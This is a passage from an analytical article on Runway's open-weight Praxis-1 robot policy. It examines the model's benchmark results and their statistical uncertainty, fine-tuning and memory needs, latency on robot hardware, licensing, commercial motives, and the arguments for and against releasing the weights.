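Adding a reasoning stage can greatly improve an ordinary policy. *ARC* (2026) reports that its reasoning recipe raised π0.5 from 28.1% to 45.0% and Cosmos3-Nano from 39.7% to 51.2%. These runs used more specific instructions than the default wording used for Praxis-1's score, so the 51.2% result doesn't show that Cosmos3-Nano has overtaken Praxis-1. But both gains are larger than Praxis-1's lead over Cosmos3-Nano, and the same recipe might well help Praxis-1.

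A language model can also learn to control the arm itself. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) starts from Qwen3.8-27B, which is about the size of Praxis-1 and succeeds 5.4% of the time. After reinforcement learning in other simulators, the model reached 37.3%, slightly above Cosmos3-Nano, but only 13.2% on complex tasks. Training in simulation departs from RoboLab's original idea, which was to test policies that had learned from real recordings and had not been run in a simulator before the test.

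Cosmic is a TAMP+FM system, meaning it combines task and motion planning with foundation models. Conventional software plans the sequence of steps and the arm's path, and the neural networks mainly identify what is on the table. Cosmic also receives depth data. Even with these advantages, its score is remarkable, since it comes within four points of Praxis-1 with about an eightieth of the parameters.

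Lakeside is the most awkward entry for Runway. It uses the same inputs as Praxis-1 and has less than a fifth of the parameters. LWM probably stands for some type of world model. If so, Praxis-1's rank as the top world action model depends partly on how NVIDIA labels the entries. Lakeside and AMP1 attempted each task 25 times instead of ten, which makes their average scores more precise but shouldn't raise them.

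The entries did not all use the same version of the benchmark, either. According to *F$^3$* (2026), the leaderboard score for one small Cosmos model comes from RoboLab 0.2.0, while the other scores it cites come from 0.1.0. How much this matters is unclear, but it is another reason not to make much of a gap of two or three points.

### The claim to beat every open VLA

In the release post, Runway wrote that Praxis-1 "outperforms every open-weight VLA". Praxis-1 outscored every other VLA on the leaderboard except BiMind v0.5, which takes the same inputs and scored 49.2%, so the claim is true only if BiMind v0.5's weights are private. Black Forest Labs listed the earlier BiMind v0.1 as closed source in September. Version 0.5 may well be closed too, but developers sometimes open a later version.

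Runway also calls Praxis-1 the top open-source robot foundation model on the leaderboard. This is true only if each of the four entries above it is closed or doesn't count as a robot foundation model. The release post compares Praxis-1 only with FLUX 3 Action, Cosmos3-Nano and π0.5, which are all open and scored lower. Some of the four higher entries may have joined the leaderboard after 11 November, so Runway didn't necessarily leave them out.

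A robot maker looking for a model to download can ignore the closed models, but they matter more for Runway's argument about video. BiMind v0.5 is a VLA, a type of model that builds on images and text, and it did at least as well as a video-based model more than three times its size. Without knowing how much robot data each model learned from, one can't say that images and text are the better starting point. But the leaderboard no longer supports the claim that world action models have overtaken VLAs, which looked plausible when Cosmos3-Nano was beating π0.5.

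### Whether chance could explain the lead

Praxis-1 succeeded in 40 more episodes than FLUX 3 Action, a lead of 3.3 percentage points. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the two success rates and *n* is the number of episodes for each policy, the standard error of the difference is

*√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ) = √( 0.4625 × 0.5375/1,200 + 0.4292 × 0.5708/1,200 ) ≈ 0.020*

or about 2 points. The lead is 1.6 times that. Two equally good policies would end up at least this far apart, in one direction or the other, in about one comparison in ten. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 points behind to 7.3 points ahead, so chance could explain the lead.

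Praxis-1 leads Cosmos3-Nano by 9.5 points, or 4.7 standard errors, and π0.5 by more than 18 points. Chance is very unlikely to explain either lead. Praxis-1 trails BiMind v0.5 by 2.9 points and Lakeside by 4.8 points. By the same calculation, the first gap could be due to chance, but the second probably isn't.

The formula treats all 1,200 episodes as independent, but they aren't, because each task has ten episodes. For example, a policy that can't distinguish a lemon from a lime will probably fail most of its attempts at any task that requires it. The correlation ρ measures how similar the outcomes within a task are. It is 0 if episodes of the same task are no more alike than episodes of different tasks, and 1 if all ten always end the same way.

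If a developer wants to know which policy would do better on new tasks of the same kind, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 9ρ). With ρ at 0.5, which is a guess, it rises from 2 points to 4.8. The lead over FLUX 3 Action would then mean very little, and the lead over Cosmos3-Nano would be only about two standard errors. This estimate is somewhat too pessimistic because all the policies faced the same tasks, and many of the same ones were probably hard for all of them, which cancels part of the variation. A task-by-task comparison would show how much of it cancels.

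When comparing the policies on these 120 tasks alone, grouping the results by task lowers the standard error. A repeat of the test would use the same tasks, so only the variation within each task counts, and the standard error is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). If ρ is 0.5, the standard error is 1.4 points and the lead over FLUX 3 Action is 2.3 standard errors.

Some further evidence suggests that this narrower lead is real. Black Forest Labs measured its own model at 42.2%, slightly below its leaderboard score, with a standard error of 0.36 points. By the usual formula, a standard error that small would require about 19,000 episodes. Praxis-1 leads this more precise figure by about 4 points, or 2.7 standard errors on the favorable assumption that all the episodes were independent.

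That calculation assumes Runway's 1,200 episodes were a typical run. A team that tests its model five times and submits the best result will gain a point or two without having a better model. *F$^3$* guards against this by running each configuration three times and reporting the run closest to the average. Runway didn't say in its release post how many times it ran the test. Praxis-1 is probably a little better than FLUX 3 Action at these tasks, but whether it would be better at others is largely unknown.

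Each task was attempted only ten times, whereas the longer preprint version of the benchmark paper, *RoboLab* (2026), recommends at least 100 attempts per task to resolve differences of less than 10 points between policies. By that rule, ten attempts are too few to establish even Praxis-1's lead over Cosmos3-Nano. The rule seems too strict for averages over all 120 tasks, because it is based on a calculation for single tasks, where ten attempts leave an uncertainty of about 30 points either way. But it is a good reason to be careful with results for smaller groups of tasks.

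### Where the lead comes from

Praxis-1's success rate falls much less than its rivals' as the tasks get harder.

| Model | Simple | Moderate | Complex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BiMind v0.5 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 32.4% |
| Praxis-1 | 46.9% | 47.9% | 40.0% |
| FLUX 3 Action | 49.1% | 39.2% | 28.2% |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 40.6% | 35.4% | 25.3% |
| π0.5 | 29.7% | 31.5% | 13.5% |

Praxis-1 has 14 fewer successes than FLUX 3 Action on simple tasks, but 34 more on moderate tasks and 20 more on complex ones. Its lead in percentage points is largest on complex tasks, but moderate tasks contribute more to the total because there are more than twice as many of them. Praxis-1 also overtakes BiMind v0.5 on complex tasks, though Lakeside and the two agentic systems still score higher.

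Video prediction alone can't explain this pattern, because FLUX 3 Action and Cosmos3-Nano also predict video and their scores drop sharply on complex tasks. Prediction may still contribute, which would suit Runway's account of the model. A policy that predicts how a scene will unfold might keep better track of a long task but gain little when it only has to drop one cup in a bin. Praxis-1's size may also matter. With only 17 complex tasks, the lead could even come from two of them. If Praxis-1 had succeeded in all ten attempts at each and FLUX 3 Action in none, those two tasks would account for the whole lead of 20 episodes.

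NVIDIA also sorts the tasks by the abilities they need, and a task can count towards more than one. Relational tasks depend on words such as "left of", "or" and "two". Praxis-1 and Cosmos3-Nano each succeeded in 207 of 420 attempts at these, and FLUX 3 Action in 208. Praxis-1's advantage over Cosmos3-Nano comes entirely from visual tasks, which test whether the policy can pick out an object by colour, size or type (38.3% against 26.1%), and procedural tasks, such as stacking and turning things upright (40.0% against 27.3%). So Praxis-1 seems no better than the older model at following complicated instructions, but better at recognising and handling objects. More or better video pretraining could explain the better handling, but so could the difference in size, again.

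Praxis-1 moved the robot a little more slowly than FLUX 3 Action did, with the gripper averaging 6.7 cm a second against 7.4, and slightly more smoothly by NVIDIA's measure. The robot failed more than half the time, which matters much more than these differences.

RoboLab can give partial credit for the subtasks a policy completes. On complex tasks, π0.5 finished only 13.5% of its attempts but earned 44% of the available credit, so it often got part of the way. The leaderboard has no partial-credit score for Praxis-1, FLUX 3 Action or BiMind v0.5, so a developer can't tell whether Praxis-1 usually fails at the last step, which some fine-tuning might fix, or never gets started.

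### Google's robot and the real Franka arm

Runway also reports one result from SimplerEnv, a set of simulated tests that recreate real robot set-ups, including the one Google used for its RT-1 policy. After fine-tuning for the robot in Google's set-up, Praxis-1 succeeded 80.0% of the time, compared with 52.4% for the original RT-1 policy.

The result suggests that Praxis-1 can adapt to an unfamiliar arm, which fits what Runway reported from its partners. It is much less useful for comparing Praxis-1 with other models. RT-1 dates from December 2022, before most of the models on the RoboLab leaderboard existed, and a 28-point lead over it is roughly what one would expect from a large model released in November 2026. Runway gives no SimplerEnv score for π0.5, Cosmos3-Nano or FLUX 3 Action after the same fine-tuning. The release post also doesn't include the number of episodes, the choice of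 tasks or the amount of fine-tuning data.

Runway's summary of its technical work gives no figures for Praxis-1 on a real Franka arm. Runway describes the model's success rate there as "competitive" with that of the previous state-of-the-art world action model, which it doesn't name. That model is most likely FLUX 3 Action, which held the record among world action models on RoboLab-120 before Praxis-1. Companies rarely call a clear win "competitive", so Praxis-1 probably performed about as well as the earlier model or slightly worse.

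Tests on real robots are usually too small to detect a lead of 3.3 points. *Asynchronous Robot Policies*, for example, used three tabletop tasks with ten trials each. If two policies both succeed about half the time, the measured difference between them after 30 trials each has a standard error of 13 points, so one could be 20 points better without the test reliably showing it. Runway would need several thousand trials of each policy to detect a 3.3-point lead with reasonable confidence. A few hundred would be enough to show whether Praxis-1's much larger lead over π0.5 in the simulator carries over to a real arm.

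## Why Runway released the weights and what developers can do with them

Any laboratory with a Franka arm and a large enough computer can now run such a comparison itself. On 11 November Runway put the weights of Praxis-1 on Hugging Face and the code for running and fine-tuning it on GitHub. Developers can load the model through LeRobot or through vLLM-Omni, which vLLM says extends its language model software to images, video and robot actions. Reactor, an online service, runs a copy for people who don't have the hardware.

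The Apache 2.0 licence has few conditions. A robot maker may change the model, sell it as part of a product and keep its own version secret. If it passes the model on, it has to include the licence, keep the copyright notices and mark the files it changed. The licence also covers any Runway patents needed to use the release, but a user who sues claiming that the release infringes a patent loses that protection. Runway offers no warranty, so if a warehouse's robot drops a crate, the warehouse generally can't make Runway pay for the damage.

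Many models with downloadable weights have stricter terms. One is RLDX-1, a robot policy from the company RLWRLD. According to OpenRAL's *rskill rldx1 mt droid nf4*, which packages a version of it, commercial users need a separate agreement with RLWRLD, and the loading software blocks commercial use by default.

Runway kept the training data private, and its list of released items doesn't include the pretraining code. Developers can therefore train Praxis-1 further but can't rebuild it from scratch.

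### Adapting it to a new robot

A company that wants a robot arm to stack parts first needs demonstrations in a format the training software can read. PickNik's *Train a VLA Policy* describes a public LeRobot dataset for a similar job, in which a seven-jointed Kinova arm stacks coloured cubes. It contains 360 demonstrations and 59,312 frames at 10 frames a second, or about 99 minutes. Each frame has images from three cameras, eight numbers for the arm's state and eight for the action (seven joints and the gripper). A script generated the demonstrations in a simulator, so PickNik didn't have to teleoperate the arm.

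The developer then has to match the robot to the model's inputs and outputs. Each camera needs a fixed place in the input, so that the model doesn't receive the wrist picture where it expects the side view. The joint numbers must be in the right order and units. They also need rescaling, because one joint may turn through 300 degrees while a gripper opens 8 cm. PickNik's dataset includes the statistics that π0.5 uses for this, the 1st and 99th percentiles of each number. A common formula is

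*scaled value = 2 × (value − q₀₁) / (q₉₉ − q₀₁) − 1*

which puts nearly all values between −1 and 1. When the policy runs, the software applies the formula in reverse. Suppose a joint ranged from −30° to 90° in the demonstrations and the policy outputs −0.5. The correct angle is 0°. If the developer has left in the statistics of another robot, whose joint ranged from −120° to 120°, the arm goes to −60°. The network has made no mistake, but the arm may hit the table. Dexmal's *DW05 Base*, a guide to another open robot model, includes this kind of mismatch in its troubleshooting advice. The remedy is to use the right statistics file or to fine-tune with the intended scaling.

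Full fine-tuning usually needs about 16 bytes of memory for each weight, most of it for the optimiser's running averages and a more precise copy of the weights. For 27.3 billion weights that is 437 GB, which requires at least six H100 processors before counting the data passing through the network. LoRA trains small added matrices instead of the original weights, which then need only 2 bytes each. If the added matrices have 1% as many numbers as the model, the total is about 59 GB, which fits on a single large workstation card with some room left. Runway points developers to tutorials for NeMo Automodel, NVIDIA's training software.

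The last step is testing. RLinf's *DreamZero Supervised Fine-Tuning and Franka Real-World Deployment* covers the same stages for DreamZero, including evaluation in simulation or on a real Franka arm. It is sensible to test first on recordings held back from training, because a scaling error shows up there without the arm moving. The arm can then make slow attempts with somebody at the stop button.

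Fine-tuning can be tedious. In its guide to fine-tuning π0, an older relative of π0.5, Trossen Robotics uses three versions of LeRobot for different stages. Its arms were not in π0's original training data, so it warns that performance may be weaker, though a small, high-quality dataset still produced useful behaviour. Built-in LeRobot support may spare Praxis-1 users some of the trouble with versions, but they will still need good demonstrations.

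### Fitting the model into memory

Most AI models store each weight in 16 bits, or 2 bytes. For Praxis-1 that comes to

*27.3 billion × 2 bytes ≈ 55 GB*

NVIDIA lists about 70 GB of memory for Praxis-1 on the RoboLab leaderboard. The other 15 GB presumably holds the networks that read the instruction and compress the images, plus the intermediate results of calculations. NVIDIA lists 69 GiB (74 GB) for FLUX 3 Action, although its 7 billion weights should need only 14 GB. The two entries may measure different things, or FLUX 3 Action may use a lot of memory for things other than its weights.

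Runway lists the RTX 5090 as supported, but the card has 32 GB of memory, far too little for the 16-bit weights alone. The most likely solution is quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits. At 4 bits, the weights take about 14 GB. Four bits allow only 16 different values, so the software also stores a scaling factor for each small group of weights, which brings the total to about 15 GB. If everything else still needs 15 GB, the model just fits.

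| Hardware | Memory | 16-bit version (about 70 GB) | 4-bit version (about 31 GB) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B200 | about 180 GB | fits | fits |
| Jetson Thor | 128 GB | fits | fits |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 96 GB | fits | fits |
| H100 | 80 GB | fits | fits |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | doesn't fit | barely fits |

Runway's release post doesn't explain how the company fits the model onto the RTX 5090. It may keep part of the model in the computer's ordinary memory and move it to the graphics card when needed, which is slower. Jetson Thor, the small computer meant to be mounted on the robot, has enough memory for either version, though the robot's other programs share that memory. NVIDIA says that 4-bit weights let a single Jetson Thor hold models of more than 175 billion parameters.

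Rounding the weights so coarsely could make a robot clumsier. But Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor* reports no measurable loss in task success after partial 4-bit quantisation of GR00T N1.7, an NVIDIA robot policy. OpenRAL's packaged version of RLDX-1 keeps the part that produces actions at 16 bits and rounds only the large network behind it. The same compromise would suit Praxis-1, because its action expert is so small that rounding it would save little.

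### How fast it might run on the robot

Speed is a harder problem than memory on Jetson Thor. According to Spider's Web's *Roboty uczą się życia, oglądając filmy w internecie. Tak trzeba żyć* (2026), Praxis-1 plans 1.6 seconds of movement at a time, the same as DreamZero, so the computer has to compute each plan in less time than that. Runway's release post has no timings for any of the supported machines.

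Memory speed sets a rough lower limit on running time. Jetson Thor can read about 273 GB a second, so reading the weights once takes at least 0.2 seconds at 16 bits (55 GB) and 0.05 seconds at 4 bits (14 GB). Sixteen denoising steps, the number DreamZero originally used, would take at least 3.2 seconds at 16 bits and 0.8 seconds at 4 bits. If only half the weights are active at each step, as in Wan 2.2, both times halve. The 4-bit version could therefore keep up in principle, but these estimates leave out the time needed for the calculations themselves.

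The closest measured case, NVIDIA's smallest Cosmos 3 policy, is less encouraging. It has 4 billion parameters and runs on a Jetson Thor. Each chunk of movement takes 1.53 seconds to compute and 2.13 seconds to carry out, so the arm never has to pause. But the arm acts on images that are between about 1.5 and 3 seconds old. If somebody moved the parts in the meantime, the gripper would miss them. Praxis-1 has nearly seven times as many parameters. If half of them were active, and computing time grew in proportion to active parameters, each chunk would take more than 5 seconds to compute.

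Good engineering can cut much of that time. Jetson AI Lab reduced GR00T N1.7's time from 125 to 39.9 milliseconds. *FlashRT*, a forum post about software for running robot models quickly, describes a video-based model with 5 billion parameters that went from about 1.2 seconds to 0.2. Speed-ups of three to six times would bring the 5-second estimate down to between 0.9 and 1.8 seconds, a range that includes the limit. NVIDIA's timing may already include similar savings, though, and Praxis-1 may use fewer steps or smaller images. Runway says the model runs "out of the box" on Jetson Thor, but a robot maker should still measure the delay before designing a product around it.

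*FlashRT* reports that π0.5 takes 17 to 18 milliseconds on the RTX 5090 and 44 to 46 on Jetson Thor, which makes the RTX 5090 roughly two and a half times as fast. It also uses far more power, which is a serious problem for a battery-powered legged robot but not for a fixed packing station.

### The reasons Runway gives

Runway's main public reason for releasing the weights is to help the United States lead in physical AI. In September, it argued that the country needs this leadership to regain its lead in manufacturing, raise productivity, and protect itself and its allies. Runway called for more investment in hardware and software, and for more openness and interoperability than American models for physical machines offered at the time.

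However, American developers had already released open robot models, such as π0.5 from Physical Intelligence in San Francisco and Cosmos 3 from NVIDIA, so it would be fairer to say that there were few of them. Apache 2.0 also gives a robot maker in Shenzhen the same rights as one in Ohio. The argument can still work if influence comes from others building on American models, since their datasets and tools would then fit American software first. But the benefit to American manufacturing would then be indirect, and Runway doesn't explain how large it expects that benefit to be.

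Interoperability makes it easier for developers to compare and switch models. A company that has recorded its demonstrations for LeRobot can try Praxis-1 and π0.5 on the same data without writing a new training program for each, and it can keep the recordings if it later finds a better model. Runway's support for common software helps more here than the release of the weights, because a developer could download the weights of a model that uses a private data format and still be unable to train it on existing recordings.

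Runway also wants hardware makers to be able to run, inspect and adapt a model as they choose. For this reason, O'Shei considers the licence more important than the benchmark ranking. He thinks hardware teams have to choose between cloud services they can't control and small policies they must train from scratch, and he values being able to run Praxis-1 on the robot without sending its data to another company. But those teams could already download π0.5 or Cosmos3-Nano, though Praxis-1 scores higher than both.

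Robotics firms that paid for a GWM-1 licence already had most of these freedoms, and according to Runway's *Video Model Licensing*, none of their data left their network. The new release is free, requires no negotiation, and lets users pass the model on. These changes would matter most to a university laboratory or a five-person start-up.

### What Runway may gain commercially

Runway hasn't presented the release as a way to make money, so any commercial motives can only be inferred, but its other products suggest some.

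The most obvious reason to release the weights is to sell help with using them. Runway directs anyone planning a deployment to its robotics team, and its earlier business included fine-tuning a policy for each customer's robot. A free model lets a company try Runway's technology for a few weeks before talking to a salesperson. Companies that get stuck on calibration or speed are likely to pay for help.

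Runway also still sells weights. Runway's *Model licensing* offers robotics companies its "World Action Model" as the base of a policy, on an annual contract that includes intermediate checkpoints, a training script and help from its researchers. It isn't clear whether this is Praxis-1 with support or a stronger private model. If it is a stronger model, Praxis-1 may serve partly as a sample. The same pitch includes the line "Open weights hand you a weaker model and a to-do list," which is awkward for a company that has just released open weights. Runway may have written it with video models in mind, since the pitch is also aimed at film studios and games companies, but robot makers do have more work to do after downloading Praxis-1.

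Hosted inference could also bring in money, but Runway hasn't published its terms with Reactor, so it is unclear whether Runway earns anything from the arrangement.

NVIDIA's interest is easier to see. It has invested in Runway, is developing a base model with it, and makes every processor on Runway's list of supported hardware. A robot maker that adopts a 27-billion-parameter policy will need a powerful chip to run it, whoever trained it. In Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026), Ming-Yu Liu, who leads NVIDIA's Cosmos work, says that keeping Cosmos open lets hardware makers customise it more easily and lets NVIDIA fit later versions more closely to what the industry needs. The second reason probably applies to Runway too, since it can learn from the problems people have when they use its model on robots Runway doesn't own.

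Releasing the weights may also have cost Runway little revenue. Several free models, including FLUX 3 Action, were already available. Few companies would pay much for a policy that fails more than half of a tabletop benchmark when they could download one nearly as good. A newcomer to robotics probably gains more from having many developers try its model than it loses in licence fees.

### How open the rivals are

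Cosmos 3 is in some ways more open than Praxis-1. Alongside the models, NVIDIA has published datasets covering robotics, simulated physics, human motion, driving and warehouses. These are useful for further training, though they are presumably only part of Cosmos 3's training data. According to CortexLM's *Cortex-Image-1-Preview*, at least one model in the family is released under OpenMDW 1.1, a permissive licence written for AI models.

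Physical Intelligence distributes π0.5 through its open-source repository, OpenPi. Jetson AI Lab's *OpenPi π₀.₅ on Jetson Thor* reports that the model was pretrained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data. Runway hasn't given a comparable total for Praxis-1 in its announcement or release post. FLUX 3 Action also has open weights, and a company choosing between it and Praxis-1 should compare the licences as well as the scores.

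Academic groups tend to disclose more. *Large Video Planner* describes a video-based robot model that Harvard's Kempner Institute is releasing with its training dataset. The OpenWAM project published several versions of one model, each trained on 600 hours of data with a different mix of video and robot recordings. One version, *pretrain_robot_only*, was trained only on robot data. Anyone can download these versions and check how much footage of people helps, the question Runway's placement experiment left open.

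### Objections to open weights

Runway can't take the weights back. If someone discovers that Praxis-1 swings an arm dangerously when a camera fails, Runway can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it. Copies also spread beyond the original page. CortexLM, for example, hosts a public copy of NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 image generator, which would stay available even if NVIDIA deleted the original.

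CortexLM made the copy because it wanted a version that wouldn't change, and a factory would want the same. A company that has spent months testing a robot with one set of weights won't want a supplier to replace them overnight, even with better ones. The same permanence is dangerous with careless users, and it makes testing before the release more important. Runway has reported no safety results from the trials it said would close the gaps.

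Runway also can't see what people do with the model. A company that hosts a policy on its own servers receives every camera image and instruction, and can refuse a request or close an account. With open weights, somebody could fine-tune Praxis-1 for a machine meant to hurt people, and Runway might never hear of it. The Apache 2.0 license doesn't forbid particular uses, and anyone who has the code can remove a technical check like the one in OpenRAL's loader.

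But monitoring would send live video to a supplier, which few warehouses or households want. Runway doesn't monitor customers with paid licences either, because it promises them that their data will stay in their own environment. A private licence does give Runway a known customer and a contract that can rule out certain uses. Giving these up by releasing the weights is a real but modest loss while other open robot policies perform about as well and Praxis-1 still fails at many simple tasks. The loss would be greater with a much more capable successor, so the decision to release Praxis-1 is a poor precedent for releasing one.

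Without the training data, developers can inspect Praxis-1 only in part. With the weights, a researcher can run thousands of tests, save the predicted video, and look for the part of the network that fails when a cup is transparent. But the researcher can't tell from the weights how many hours of robot recordings Runway used, or whether the training data included scenes resembling a benchmark. People also can't find out whether Runway used their videos. Runway probably has no right to republish much of the web footage it trained on, which is a fair reason to withhold the files. It could still publish how many hours of each kind of video it used and how much of it came with robot actions.

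### Adoption by early December

There is little evidence yet of how many people use Praxis-1. Runway's release post names no users beyond the three launch partners. Support in LeRobot, vLLM-Omni and NVIDIA's training software was ready at release, so it reflects preparation by the companies involved more than developer demand.

Download figures would be a weak measure of adoption. Hugging Face doesn't track downloads for some robot models, including Dexmal's and OpenRAL's. Where it does, the count includes downloads by automated systems and by people who never connect the model to a robot. Derived models are also hard to count, because the licence allows companies to keep them private. A robot maker that began recording demonstrations in mid-November might well still be testing, and would have little reason to announce it.

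No outside team appears to have published its own test on a physical robot yet. Spider's Web reports a trial on a real Franka arm in which Praxis-1 completed 88 of 100 attempts at simple tasks and FLUX 3 Action completed 80. The tester isn't identified in the article but was presumably Runway. This is most likely the test that Runway summarised as "competitive". That caution was justified, because the 8-point difference has a standard error of about 5 points, which gives a 95% interval from 2 points behind to 18 ahead for Praxis-1.

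NVIDIA has paused submissions to its leaderboard while it revises the process, but laboratories can still publish their own results. O'Shei leaves open whether models of this kind will work when an unexpected contact makes the predicted video wrong, as could happen if a part stuck to the one beneath it. He expects only real work on partners' hardware to answer this question. Because the weights are public, a laboratory that isn't a partner could test this by fine-tuning Praxis-1 and π0.5 on the same demonstrations, then running both with a few of the parts glued together.
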